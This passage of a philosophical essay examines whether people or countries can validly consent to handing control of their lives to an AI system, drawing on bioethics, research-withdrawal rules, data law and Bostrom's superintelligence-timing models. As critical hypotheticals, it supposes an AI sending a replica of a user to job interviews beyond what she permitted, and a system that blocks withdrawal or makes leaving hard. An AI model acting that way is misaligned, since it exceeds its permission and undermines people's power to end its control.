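Sakr (2025), in *Can unpredictability undermine consent?*, makes the legal version of the argument in reply to Joona Räsänen's claim that abortion is a transformative experience. The law requires disclosure and a free choice, but it has never required a patient to foresee who she will become. Sakr adds that refusing can be just as unpredictable, since a woman who continues a pregnancy also faces changes she can't predict. If that ignorance ruled out consent to abortion, it would also rule out consent to continuing the pregnancy. This point has less force in the personal handover, because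 a woman who turns the company down goes back to a life she knows fairly well.

But the comparison with ordinary life has weaknesses. Marriage and a new job mostly change a person gradually, and people can reconsider along the way. Someone who dislikes her new city can usually move back. A psilocybin session can change a person in an afternoon, and stopping treatment afterward won't undo the change. Smith and Sisti make much the same point themselves when they explain why psilocybin calls for more careful consent than ordinary therapy, which patients can stop after seeing how it affects them.

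Parenthood is a closer match, because it is sudden and irreversible. But people considering having a child can draw on having loved someone, gone without sleep, grown up in some sort of family, and perhaps looked after a little brother or a dog. Very little in ordinary life prepares anyone for losing the sense of being a separate self. The relationship also differs, because a doctor has a professional duty of care towards someone who is ill and knows less than she does. She may therefore need better-informed consent from her patient than two partners need from each other.

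These replies make psychedelic therapy a harder case than marriage. But if marriage is unproblematic because it is gradual and people can leave it, then consent does not depend on foreseeing the result.

Some of the everyday examples don't involve consent. A woman who moves to Lisbon doesn't permit anyone to do anything that would otherwise wrong her. Taking a job does involve consent, because it permits an employer to tell her how to spend her day. But legislators and courts have long restricted what employers can demand, so she doesn't have to foresee every abuse to be protected. The employment example therefore supports consent to an unknown future within limits that other people have already set. There has been little time to set such limits for AI systems that run people's lives.

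### A right to discover who one will become

In the four-step argument, the prospect of transformation counts against consent, but Akhlaghi (2022), in *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy*, thinks it strengthens a person's claim to decide for herself. He asks when other people may interfere with such a choice. In his example, Siavash is thinking of leaving a well-paid city job to teach, and his friend Shireen wonders whether to try to stop him. She can't justify stopping him by claiming that teaching would be bad for him, because neither of them knows whether it would be. Nor can she easily appeal to his interests, because his interests as a teacher may differ from his present ones. But interference must sometimes be permissible, or we would have to let someone go on a killing spree to find out what it is like.

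Akhlaghi's solution is that people facing a transformative choice have a moral right to choose freely to find out what their life will be like afterwards and who they will become. He bases this right on the value of helping to shape who one becomes. Others may interfere only when something outweighs the right, as the victims' lives do in the case of the killer. The right is stronger the more a choice is likely to change someone's core values, so interfering with a decision to go to university needs more justification than interfering with a decision to eat a first cheeseburger. Even arguing with someone can violate the right, for example if Shireen argues as though she knew what teaching would be like for Siavash.

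Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald (2025), in *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, reply that Akhlaghi hasn't shown that any such right exists. They point out that he calls it highly plausible and names the value behind it, then just assumes that others' duty not to interfere follows. They argue that his account handles unknowable outcomes no better than the accounts he rejects. In their view, the right can't hold for a wide range of transformative choices, and it would also apply to many choices that are unlikely to transform anyone. They accept what they see as his main insight, that people are justified in interfering with transformative choices much less often than they suppose, but they don't think a new right is needed to explain it.

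Silver (2026), in *Don't Tell Me to Change*, accepts Akhlaghi's right and adds a right *not* to be transformed. His example is Sarah Connor in *The Terminator*, whose future son will be needed to save humanity. Silver thinks that even if she ought to have the child, demanding that she do so would wrong her. He makes a similar claim about someone whose spouse expects them to move to a very different country. This right would matter if an employer made its staff let an AI system run their careers.

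Even if Akhlaghi is right, his conclusion doesn't settle whether the woman's consent is valid. If she has a right against interference, her friends should stay out of her decision, but it doesn't follow that her consent permits the company to do what it does next. The basis of the right also fits the handover awkwardly. If the right is meant to protect her part in shaping who she becomes, she would be using that freedom once to hand over many of the later decisions that would have let her keep shaping herself.

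### What the woman in the personal handover has permitted

In some respects the personal handover is an easier case than psilocybin. The changes would probably come slowly, and the woman has some idea of what it is like to have others decide things for her, since parents, bosses and perhaps an accountant have already done so. But gradual change protects her only if she notices it and can still withdraw. *Transient or transformative?* (2026) suggests worrying less about consent to psychedelics because the drug only begins the change, and lasting transformation depends on what patients do about it afterwards, when sober. The woman may have no such period after the handover, because the system would still be arranging her new life while she worked out what she thought of it.

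She may also face outcomes that nobody has conceived of. Kious and colleagues describe a doctor who prescribes a new diabetes drug and tells her patient everything she knows about it. The doctor has no reason to suspect it, but a toxin has contaminated the entire supply, and the drug poisons him. He would have refused if he had known. Kious and colleagues still think his consent was valid, and that seems right, since the doctor did nothing to mislead him and couldn't have told him more.

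So an outcome that nobody thought of doesn't by itself cancel a permission. But in this example the doctor does the kind of thing the patient agreed to, which is to give him a drug for his diabetes, and only the result is a surprise. In the handover, the *kind of act* might be a surprise as well. Suppose the system puts the woman's savings into a fund that collapses in a type of financial crisis no economist had imagined. It still did what she permitted, which was to invest her money. Now suppose it builds a replica of her from her messages and sends it to job interviews in her name, which no one had thought of when she signed. She said the system could manage her career, but it is far from obvious that this permission covers the replica.

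A waiver can cover unimagined results of the acts it permits, but it doesn't automatically cover unimagined acts. On Dougherty's account, there would be little evidence that she meant to include the replica, and a good deal at stake, so the company should ask her first. Asking would be sensible, but the system would no longer have the final say, and the more often it had to check what she meant, the closer it would come to being an adviser.

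She could try to avoid this by permitting anything the system judges to be good for her. That sets a limit of sorts, but the system would decide where it lay. Manson's donor can tell roughly where research ends and selling her data begins, and could complain if the biobank crossed that line. The woman would have no comparable line to point to. The view that people can consent to not knowing is therefore convincing when they know what kinds of things others will be allowed to do to them, but much weaker when they also give up the power to decide that.

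### What the company owes her

The contaminated drug also differs from the handover in that the doctor had no reason to expect a surprise, while a company that sells a very capable general system has every reason to expect several. If valid consent requires the person seeking it to do everything possible to support a good choice, the company has to say plainly that it expects surprises. It also has to explain how the system may change what its users want, even if it loses customers as a result. Smith and Sisti ask the same of doctors when being candid might weaken a treatment.

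Whether a business must discuss its customers' values with them depends on how vulnerable they are. A wine waiter has no such duty, but making money can't be what excuses him, because doctors get paid too. The case for duties like a doctor's is therefore strong when a company's system controls a woman's health and livelihood, and much weaker when an app moves her savings between two funds.

Profit matters more after the woman in the handover has agreed. If the company earns more when the system makes more decisions, it has a reason to read her agreement broadly in every doubtful case. A doctor paid per operation has a similar temptation, but has to get the patient's consent again before the next one. The woman has agreed not to be asked, so someone other than the company would have to judge what her agreement covers.

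## The view that a bad enough present can justify the leap

Someone who can't tell what a new life would be like still knows a good deal about the life she has. If that life is bad enough, she may have good reason to choose the new one without being able to imagine it. Jacobs thought transformative treatments rule out one part of informed consent, the patient's chance to choose what fits her own values. Choosing for this reason would help with that part, because she can apply her values to the life she wants to leave, though not to one she has never lived.

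### Four outcomes for gender transition

The philosopher McKinnon made this argument about gender transition, which is often transformative in both of Paul's senses. She considers four outcomes, in which a trans person either transitions or doesn't, and is either happy or unhappy. For many trans people, being happy without transitioning is so unlikely that they can ignore it. They know this because living without transitioning has made them deeply unhappy, and has led many to depression or suicide attempts. So they are choosing between near-certain unhappiness and an unknown chance of happiness.

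Some invented numbers show why the unknown proportions may not matter. Suppose unhappiness is worth −10 with or without transition. Call the value of a happy life after transition *x* and its probability *p*. Transition is then worth

*p* × *x* + (1 − *p*) × (−10)

and this is more than −10 whenever *p* is above zero and *x* is above −10. The person doesn't need an estimate of either number. Someone considering Dracula's offer did need one, because she liked her human life and could lose by leaving it.

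The argument depends on the assumption that being unhappy after the change is no worse than being unhappy before it. If an unhappy life after transition were worth −30 and a happy one 10, transition would be the better bet only if *p* were above one half, so the person would need to know the odds after all. The argument is therefore strongest for people who have little left to lose. McKinnon left open how decision theory should handle such choices. The philosopher Daniel Villiger later proposed a formal account and then considered psychedelic therapy.

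### Villiger's four quantities

Villiger compares a severely depressed patient with Paul's blind saxophonist. The saxophonist likes his life and has built his music and his sense of himself around hearing and touch, so surgery threatens something he values. The depressed patient wants to be rid of her present outlook, and treatment can't work without changing it, so for her the transformation is the purpose of the treatment. Villiger thinks doctors should tell patients explicitly that the treatment is meant to transform them, and show them how former patients describe the change.

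He doesn't claim that misery justifies trying anything, since the treatment might make matters worse. The patient also needs to know four things, at least roughly:

1. how likely the treatment is to improve her life overall
2. how large the improvement would be
3. how likely it is to make her life worse
4. how much worse it would be

He measures the chance of improvement by response rates, the share of patients whose symptoms eased markedly. These ranged from 45 to 100 per cent across studies, with a pooled figure of 57 per cent. He measures the size of the improvement by remission, meaning that symptoms had largely gone. Remission rates ranged from 20 to 58 per cent, with a pooled figure of 45 per cent. He adds that 6 to 14 months after their last session, an average of 76 per cent of participants rated the experience among the most meaningful of their lives.

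Villiger cites low figures for harm. Two research groups, one at Johns Hopkins with 250 participants and one in Switzerland with 110, found negative symptoms after the sessions in 0.9 per cent of participants. A review of 43 studies found no serious long-term harm caused directly by the drug. He concludes that patients like those in the trials can make a choice that fits their values, and so can give informed consent even by a standard as demanding as Jacobs's. These patients would rely on data instead of imagination, which Paul accepts when the data are good enough.

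These data may not measure the right thing. A count of negative symptoms would miss a case where a patient recovers from depression but she or her husband dislikes who she has become. Jacobs's figure of 5 per cent for people whose values changed for the worse isn't directly comparable, because it comes from different studies, but it suggests that 0.9 per cent understates the risk of an unwelcome transformation. The 76 per cent were also judging the experience after it had changed them.

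Depression has usually transformed patients already, and treatment may restore the person they were before, a point Villiger mentions only in a note. A patient who remembers that person has some idea of who she hopes to become, although she can't know in advance that the drug will work. This makes her choice easier to defend, but also less like the choice to become a vampire.

Villiger qualifies his conclusion. The trials excluded people with psychotic or bipolar disorders, or a family history of them, and gave participants careful preparation and support. If clinics relax those conditions as the therapy spreads, the harms may grow. He wants researchers to study each change, and clinics to stop relaxing the conditions if the benefits no longer outweigh the risks.

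### People who only want to stop smoking

The argument may fail for smokers. Villiger doubts that most of them suffer from their present lives as severely depressed people do. Many smokers in the psilocybin study came to see quitting as a minor result of the treatment, and he infers that smoking hadn't been making their lives very bad and that they hadn't understood what the treatment would mean for them. If so, this argument couldn't have made their choice rational, and their consent wasn't informed.

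The inference is shaky, because the smokers' repeated earlier attempts to quit suggest that they minded smoking quite a lot. Perhaps the drug changed what they cared about, and quitting then seemed minor beside everything else. But that explanation is also a problem for Villiger, because it means a person may know exactly what she wants to escape, escape it, and find that she has also undergone a much larger change that she never asked for.

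His practical advice seems sound either way, because a bad present gives someone a reason to change it, but not necessarily to choose the most drastic option. He advises smokers to first try treatments whose effects are easier to foresee, and to consider psychedelics only if those fail and they still badly want to stop.

### Superintelligence as surgery

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies similar reasoning to everyone alive. He imagines a patient with severe heart disease. Without an operation she can expect to live for some months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. She might die on the operating table, but if she survives she gains many years in better health. Humanity is the patient, and its fatal condition is ordinary mortality, which kills about 170,000 people a day. Yampolskiy and others have likened building superintelligence to Russian roulette.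 Bostrom thinks this is wrong because people who refuse to play Russian roulette are safe, whereas people who do without superintelligence will still die, if more slowly.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He takes the average person to have 40 years left without it. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

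(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds whenever *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 per cent.

In the discussion under the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said that he chose 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily, and that it would be highly misleading to call a 97 per cent risk acceptable. The model shows only that life expectancy would rise. In his later models, safety improves over time, and in most of them the best course is to develop the technology quickly and then pause, typically for months or a few years, before full use.

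### What a year of the new life is worth

Bostrom also lets the quality of life change. Let *q* be how good a year after the launch is compared with a year now. In the 60-year case, launching is then worthwhile if

(1 − *x*) × 60 × *q* > 40

If later life is twice as good, the highest tolerable risk rises from 33 to 67 per cent, and if it is ten times as good, to 93 per cent. His tables cover these two values and *q* = 1, but no case in which life gets worse. Suppose a year after the launch is worth half a year now. Sixty such years are worth 30 of the present kind, which is less than the 40 people already expect, so the case for launching fails even if the risk of death is zero. It fails whenever *q* is below two thirds.

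Halving the quality hardly matters in the 1,400-year case, where the limit is still 94 per cent, but only because the model counts a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Bostrom's medium setting discounts future years by 3 per cent annually. At that rate, 40 expected years are worth about 18 and 1,400 are worth about 33. Half of 33 is less than 18, so once again no risk is low enough to accept.

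In Bostrom's timing tables, the best time to launch can depend heavily on *q*. With the same 3 per cent discount, a 50 per cent risk of death and no prospect of making the system safer, the best choice in his model is never to launch if later life is as good as life now, but to launch as soon as possible if later life is twice as good.

People can't know *q* before a transformative change, just as they can't know the value of thriving as a vampire before becoming one. Bostrom has grounds for expecting *q* to be high. He writes about restored joints, cured cancers and regrown neurons in Alzheimer's patients, and people know quite well what it is to want those. They know much less about what it would be like to live for centuries in a world reshaped by superintelligent systems, or what they would care about by then. Someone who values making her own decisions might score that life at 0.5 now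 and at 3 after it has changed her. The model also requires *q* to be positive. One commenter argued that a botched launch could leave large numbers of people in inescapable servitude, in which case extra years would make things worse.

### One operation for many patients

A heart patient decides for herself whether to risk surgery, but launching superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone, including people who had refused. In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that the analysis treats the patient's preferences as irrelevant and leaves the decision to a social planner who adds up welfare. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably does make the final decision, and that analysing the trade-offs can inform her choice. He thinks one can work out how the options would affect people without first settling who should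 choose.

That is a reasonable defence of the calculation, but a weaker defence of the surgery comparison, which appeals to readers partly because they assume the patient consented.

Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor should, other things equal, prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable. Suppose a launch would give everyone who survives it 60 more years. By his formula, a person with 5 years left gains on average if the risk of death is below about 92 per cent, but a person with 55 years left gains only if it is below about 8 per cent. At a risk of 30 per cent, the first person gains 37 years on average and the second loses 13. An average of 40 years hides this difference, so deciding for others needs some other justification.

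Another commenter noticed a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk figure could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, the simple model treats a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies the same as a plan to kill 97 per cent of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Bostrom answered that the simple model ignores how benefits and losses are distributed, and that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to progress even if the outcomes match. He is surely right, but he thereby concedes that we can't tell from life-years whether a launch would wrong anyone. That might depend on whether people gave permission, which the formula leaves out.

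Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom "says not a word about consent" and finds the omission shockingly elitist. He would require informed consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population, but not from everyone, which he thinks would amount to a ban. He is right that Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. It considers people's differing interests, their discount rates and their feelings for their grandchildren, but not whether anyone needs their agreement. The charge of elitism is harder to sustain, because Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and a paper can assess the consequences of a launch without addressing consent to it. But anyone who used the paper to justify a launch would have to address consent as well.

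### What people want besides more years

Kulveit also complained that the model doesn't count some things ordinary people want. They want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they understand. Haggstrom suspects that the average person wouldn't accept a 95 per cent, 20 per cent or even 1 per cent risk of being killed by AI in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He offers no survey, but the guess is plausible.

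Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does consider love for other people. An old woman may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they may want an earlier one for hers, and he thinks these preferences roughly cancel out. In the discussion under the paper, he added that he doesn't endorse looking only at the interests of people now alive, and that he was working out what one part of a more complicated morality implies. As for understanding the world, he said that most technology is already a black box to most people, and that AI could explain things better and perhaps improve our minds. But improving a person's mind would satisfy her wish to understand the world by changing her, which may not be what she wanted.

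Even a fairly mild concern for future generations, which Bostrom's basic timing model omits, greatly lengthens the wait it recommends. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the model's best wait is about 8 months, with a life expectancy of 1,120 years. One commenter calculated that if people would give up 10 per cent of that life expectancy for the sake of future generations, the wait would become 11 years, and they could still expect to live for 1,008 years.

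### An operation nobody has had

A heart surgeon can tell her patient how earlier patients fared. Villiger's argument depends on records like these for its four quantities. No such records exist for superintelligence, so the probability of disaster and the value of *q* are both guesses. The first patient to receive a new operation or drug can consent without such records, but trials start with a few volunteers while everyone else waits for the results.

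Bostrom's proposed pause before full use would provide some of the missing information, because researchers could study the actual system. He models a series of pass-or-fail safety tests, which he expects to distinguish clearly terrible systems from those that aren't obviously terrible, but usually not a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe from a 20 per cent one. Even a perfect test of this kind would measure only *x*, not how much a year of the new life was worth.

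The paper also cites a study that asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year of life they would give up for excellent health. More than two thirds would give up at most a month. The people who made decisions on the patients' behalf consistently underestimated the patients' reluctance to give up time. The argument from a bad present relies on what the person living it knows about it, and others who decide for that person seem to lack that knowledge.

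### When the present is bad enough for a handover

Suppose the woman in the personal handover is deep in debt, has an illness that three doctors have failed to control, and dreads going to work. She knows what she wants to leave, and if the company has honest records of several thousand similar customers, she may also have a rough idea of Villiger's four quantities. Her choice could then be reasonable even though she can't imagine the life ahead. The company's first customers wouldn't have those records. If she is instead only bored with managing her pension, she is closer to the saxophonist, because she has a life she mostly likes and could lose.

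She should also ask whether a smaller change would do. A debt adviser and a fourth doctor might fix most of what is wrong while leaving her in charge. Several of Bostrom's critics argued similarly that medicine might let people live much longer without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify waiting longer.

A country is less likely to meet these conditions. No other country has tried a national handover, and citizens disagree about how bad things are, often depending on how well they themselves are doing. Because the handover has no end date, the decision should depend on how the country would fare without it over several decades. A government in a debt crisis or a war may know that this year is dreadful, but one dreadful year is poor evidence about the decades ahead.

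## The view that consent must continue and be open to withdrawal

A person who accepts an unknown future to escape a bad present may end up worse off, and the mistake will harm her much less if she can go back. This suggests another condition on consent. Someone can agree to a future she can't foresee, but her agreement stays valid only while she can still withdraw it. The surrogacy contract that let the woman decide after the birth already showed the appeal of this condition.

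The condition also provides a reply to the four-step argument, according to which she must understand her future life before agreeing to it. Because her consent must last throughout the arrangement and she can withdraw it at any time, she can learn what the new life is like by living it, and stop if she can't accept it.

### From an emergency exit to a general right

The ninth point of *The Nuremberg Code* lets subjects end an experiment if they have reached a physical or mental state in which continuing seems impossible to them. Losing interest or disliking the researcher wouldn't be enough. Later rules dropped this condition. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, adopted in 1964 and last revised in 2024, lets participants withdraw at any time without reprisal. Under it, researchers also remain responsible for protecting participants even after they have consented.

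Federally funded researchers in the United States must follow similar rules, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). They must tell participants that they can stop at any time without penalty or loss of benefits they would otherwise have had. Where relevant, they must also warn of currently unforeseeable risks, explain what withdrawing would involve, and share significant new findings during the study. The same rules allow "broad consent" to future research on stored samples, even if the samples are kept indefinitely. Researchers must then tell donors that the studies may include some they would have refused, and that they can stop taking part.

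The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, applies this idea to personal data. Under its *Article 7 Conditions for consent*, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, but withdrawal doesn't make a company's earlier use of the data unlawful. An explanatory passage, reproduced by GDPR-Text, says that people who can't withdraw without detriment haven't consented freely, which makes the ability to withdraw a condition of valid consent from the start. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, also recommends asking people for consent again at suitable intervals, according to a summary by the consultancy Aphaia.

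### Why participants may leave when furniture makers may not

Schaefer and Wertheimer (2010), in *The Right to Withdraw from Research*, were surprised at how little had been written to justify the right to withdraw, which almost everyone accepts. They reject the simplest argument for it, that consent by its nature has to continue. Consent to sex does work that way, but if every agreement depended on continuing consent, no contract could bind anyone. For example, a furniture maker who agrees to deliver 500 beds to a hotel by 1 June, or pay a penalty, can't escape the penalty by announcing in May that he no longer consents.

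They also reject the argument that participants can stop when they like because they are doing a favour. A man who offers to help a friend move a bureau is also doing a favour, but he shouldn't walk off when they are halfway down the stairs.

Schaefer and Wertheimer's own case for a right to withdraw from research rests on five reasons. Researchers know far more about a study than participants do, and participants can't tell beforehand how burdensome they will find it. Researchers can guard against dropouts by recruiting extra people, but a participant can't spread her risk over dozens of trials. Research often involves the body, which law and custom protect more strictly than property. Finally, the right helps the public trust researchers, who lost much of that trust through scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. Schaefer and Wertheimer think the strength of the right depends on how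 far these reasons apply.

Most of these reasons apply to the personal handover at least as well as to a drug trial. The company knows much more about its system than the woman does, and neither knows how she will find living under it. The company can lose one customer in a thousand without much trouble, but she has only one career and one body. The reasons that don't involve the body can be enough by themselves to justify a right to withdraw. For example, American law gives people who buy from a door-to-door salesman three days to change their minds, and he isn't allowed to offer them a discount for giving up that right.

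McConnell's *The Inalienable Right to Withdraw from Research* (2010) comes closer than any of the five reasons to addressing a change of values. McConnell suggests that participants who have finished a survey, and seem to have nothing further at stake, might still have come to object morally to the study and not want to be complicit in it. A transformative choice makes such changes likely, so the more a choice may change someone, the more reason there is to let her withdraw.

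The option to withdraw protects the woman only if she would want to use it. A system that has arranged her life for ten years may have shaped what she wants. She may stay because the life suits her, or because she has stopped imagining any other. Her staying is therefore weaker evidence of consent than a participant's staying in a drug trial, unless the drug is one like psilocybin, which may also change what participants want.

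### Whether someone can give up the right

Suppose a new drug is safe but so expensive that the researcher can't afford a single dropout. Each participant takes it and wears a clip on one finger for five minutes. In *Against the Inalienable Right to Withdraw from Research* (2008), Eric Chwang thinks participants may promise to keep the clip on and be held to it, since the study couldn't go ahead otherwise. In his view, a right that people can't waive gives them less control, because they can't choose what to do with it. He compares enforcing the promise to charging a tenant who moves out early for the rest of the lease, and regards neither as wrongful coercion. He accepts that a waiver might sometimes bind even a participant for whom carrying on has come to seem impossible, though the Nuremberg judges allowed such a person to leave.

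Chwang claims only that people may *sometimes* waive the right to withdraw. John Stuart Mill argued that nobody may sell himself into slavery, because giving up all future freedom defeats the purpose of protecting freedom. Chwang replies that a research participant gives up very little, such as a lie-in on the morning of a blood test, and only until the study ends. But he allows that the right might be inalienable in an experiment that lasted for life and severely restricted what its subjects could do. Handing over control of one's money, health and career with no way to take it back looks much more like that experiment than like the finger clip.

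Chwang also relies on participants being able to turn down the study easily. Employers can pressure workers who need wages, one by one, into giving up a protection they would all prefer to keep. Researchers usually can't, because they struggle to find volunteers. An AI company's power over its users might become more like an employer's, for example if lenders came to prefer customers who let an AI system run their finances.

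Schaefer and Wertheimer are less certain than Chwang that people can generally waive the right to withdraw. They leave the moral question aside and ask what rules institutions should adopt. They point out that a minimum wage would protect nobody if workers could waive it, and that researchers could likewise require people to waive the right to withdraw before joining a study. But they describe a trial in which a limited penalty seems sensible. Patients badly want an experimental treatment, and the researchers will provide it only if the patients fill in questionnaires 1, 6 and 12 months after it ends. Each patient leaves a deposit and gets it back after completing the last questionnaire. By that stage nobody is doing anything to the patients' bodies, and the patients know what a questionnaire involves. Schaefer and Wertheimer leave open whether to allow such deposits, partly because a rule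 allowing them might also allow much worse cases.

McConnell defends the stricter position that participants can't give away the right to withdraw. He notes, among other legal parallels, that American law doesn't recognize a patient's waiver of the right to sue for malpractice. Federal research rules similarly forbid consent forms that make participants waive their legal rights.

Warren Capell, Matthew Wynia and their co-authors make a narrower proposal in CU Anschutz's *Should Participants in Clinical Trials Be Able to Withdraw from Passive Follow-Up?* (2021). They argue that researchers may keep following the health of people who leave a trial, without contacting them, if the researchers disclosed this at the start. Under stricter guidance from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), researchers must stop collecting new information from private medical records after a participant withdraws,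 but they can review what they already have and check public records, for instance to see whether the person is still alive.

The waivers that Chwang, and Schaefer and Wertheimer, find plausible are all brief or narrow, and the participant can picture what she is giving up. Their arguments therefore do little to support someone who wants to waive the right to leave an arrangement *because* it will change her in ways she can't picture.

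### Operations that nobody can undo

People validly consent to irreversible procedures, which seems to be a problem for the view. Chwang mentions amputation and blood transfusion, and sterilization and kidney donation are other familiar examples. He thinks irreversibility is a reason to make surer that the person wants the procedure, not to forbid it. Medical practice often takes this approach. For example, American rules normally require patients to wait at least 30 days after signing a consent form before a federally funded sterilization.

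The view that consent must continue can accommodate these cases, because withdrawing consent means stopping what others are doing, not undoing what they have done. The patient can call off the sterilization until the anaesthetic takes effect. She may regret it afterwards, but the surgeon is no longer doing anything that needs her permission. A kidney donor can likewise change his mind on the way to the operating theatre but can't ask for the kidney back a year later. Hardly anyone would say that the transplant team now holds it without his consent.

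Bone marrow donation is harder, because someone else comes to depend on the donor's agreement before he has carried it out. In the days before many transplants, doctors destroy the patient's own marrow with chemotherapy or radiation. If the donor backs out then, the patient will probably die. Registries warn donors about this, but a donor can still refuse. In 1978 a Pennsylvania judge declined even to order a man to give marrow to his dying cousin, though he condemned the refusal. (The man had gone through some tests but hadn't agreed to donate.)

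A donor who backs out at the last moment for no good reason does something terribly wrong, though he still has the right to do it. Schaefer and Wertheimer allow for this when they observe that people can have a justified legal right to act wrongly. But a right to withdraw is of little use to a decent person if using it would kill someone. When others will come to rely on an agreement, any second thoughts should therefore come before they do.

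These irreversible consents are easier to accept for two reasons. First, their effects are limited. A woman who is sterilized can no longer conceive, but she still decides everything else, including whether to adopt. Second, doctors can describe what happened to many earlier patients, including those who regretted the procedure, and can explain that regret is more likely among people who choose sterilization when young. Earlier cases can't be essential, since someone had to be the first to donate a kidney, but that donor knew roughly what he was giving up and that the surgeons would take only the kidney.

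Ceding control to an AI system lacks both features. Its effects extend to whatever the system decides, and the first customers or the first country would have no predecessors to ask. Unlike a surgeon, the system also doesn't finish its work. It will make another decision about the woman tomorrow, and that decision needs a permission that is still in force. The right comparison is a patient who lets a surgeon operate again whenever he thinks best, for the rest of her life. Few people would accept her consent as valid if she couldn't withdraw it.

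### Data inside a trained model

AI training on personal data falls between the single operation and the permanent surgeon, because the training ends but the model stays in use. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) calls the resulting difficulty the temporality problem. A person can consent in a moment but can't withdraw in the same way. Training on her data slightly changes many of the numbers that make up the model, so the model contains no file of her data to delete. Developers could retrain the model without her data, but that is slow and very expensive. They may also have already adapted the model for new purposes, and its output may be circulating online, where it can become training data for other models.

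Researchers have worked on "machine unlearning", which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. In one method, SISA, developers divide the data into portions, or shards, and train on each one separately. With 20 equal shards, removing one person's data would mean retraining on at most a twentieth of the total. Pistilli and Trevelin call such methods promising but say that they are computationally difficult at scale and can't recall content the model has already produced. They are also doubtful about the French privacy regulator's recommendation that providers retrain their models periodically to honour people's requests, since this would use so many resources. Stem-cell researchers have a comparable problem. As *Reconceptualizing the right to withdraw in stem cell research* (2026) explains, a donor's cells can multiply indefinitely, spread around the world and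 turn into many derivatives.

European law only partly helps people who withdraw their consent. They may be entitled to have their data erased, but ISW Legal's *Article 17 Right to erasure ('right to be forgotten')* lists exceptions such as public interest and free expression. A company may also have a legal basis other than consent. According to EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if the chance of anyone getting people's data out of it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. If the training was unlawful, regulators can order the company to erase the dataset or even the model, where that is proportionate. But if the company has made the model anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, even if the training broke the law.

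A blogger who withdraws consent might therefore get her posts deleted while the model goes on using what it learned from them. The legal test is whether anyone could still identify her from the model, but a strict defender of continuing consent would ask whether the company is still benefiting from something she no longer permits.

Schaefer and Wertheimer would probably be less troubled. They argue that information about a body isn't part of the body, and that nobody thinks of the hair on a barber's floor as himself. They therefore think a right to take back data would need its own justification, such as privacy or the danger of discrimination. That seems right, and it limits what the blogger's case can show about a handover. The case is good evidence that withdrawal can become technically very hard after a single step, but a model that once learned from you is a much less serious matter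 than a system that still decides whether you can afford to move house.

The EDPB suggests that companies leave a reasonable time between collecting data and training on it, and offer people an unconditional opt-out during that time. Like the 30-day wait before sterilization, this gives people a chance to refuse before the irreversible step. In a shorter article, also called *Can AI Be Consentful?* (2025), Pistilli suggests involving people again whenever a system gains new abilities, so that their permission covers what the system can now do.

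### What the woman would need in order to leave

The woman in the personal handover could be free to withdraw whenever she likes and still give the system the final say over each decision while the arrangement lasts. She could have the power to end the whole arrangement without the power to reject a single decision and keep the rest. This distinction would disappear if she could dismiss the system on Monday, cancel a job application, and reinstate the system on Tuesday. A short notice period, or a rule against returning at once, would preserve it. Continuing consent is therefore compatible with ceding control, but only if she can take that control back by ending the arrangement.

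The woman must be able to leave without relying on the system itself. If it controls her money, she needs a way to leave that doesn't require it to approve a payment. She would also need her accounts and medical records in a form that a human adviser or another company could use. The company may stop providing its service when she leaves, since she has no claim to that, but it must not keep her savings or charge a fee large enough to trap her. Pistilli and Trevelin also describe an "autonomy trap", in which people consent to a use of their data that later narrows their options, as when a lender's algorithm learns from their financial histories and then restricts their credit. A company that knew everything about the woman could similarly use that knowledge to make leaving unattractive.

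She might reasonably accept some limits on leaving. If she knows that she panics when markets fall, she could agree to wait 30 days before taking back control of her savings. This agreement resembles Chwang's finger clip, because she can see what she is giving up and when she will get it back. A promise never to take back control of her money, health or career would be different, because it would have no end date.

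Withdrawing consent also wouldn't give her back the years she had spent under the system or the profession it had steered her out of. The system should therefore tell her before it takes any step she couldn't reverse, such as selling her home, and leave her time to end the arrangement first. If the company replaces the system with a much more capable one, it should ask for her consent again, because she agreed only to the earlier one.

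### What a country would need

In the national handover, withdrawal would require a legal procedure for ending the arrangement that the system couldn't block or delay. The country would also need elections through which citizens could call for withdrawal, and enough people who still knew how to write a budget and command an army. After relying on the system for decades, the country might no longer have enough of those people, and its citizens would then be unable to use their legal right to withdraw.

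The marrow donor's problem would come up too. A government that took back control of defence during a war might get its own soldiers killed and leave its allies exposed. Pensioners and lenders would have made plans around the system's budgets. The country would need to identify which commitments would make leaving dangerous, and hold its debate before the system made them.

A power to leave may not be enough when nobody has to use it. People who find the arrangement tolerable may never ask whether they still agree, and those born after the vote were never asked. One remedy would be for the system's authority to lapse every few years unless voters renewed it, so that inaction returned control to people. Under a handover with no end date, inaction would leave the system in control. On this view, voters could validly approve such a handover only if they kept a power to end it that they could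 actually use.

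## The view that a majority can authorize the choice for everyone

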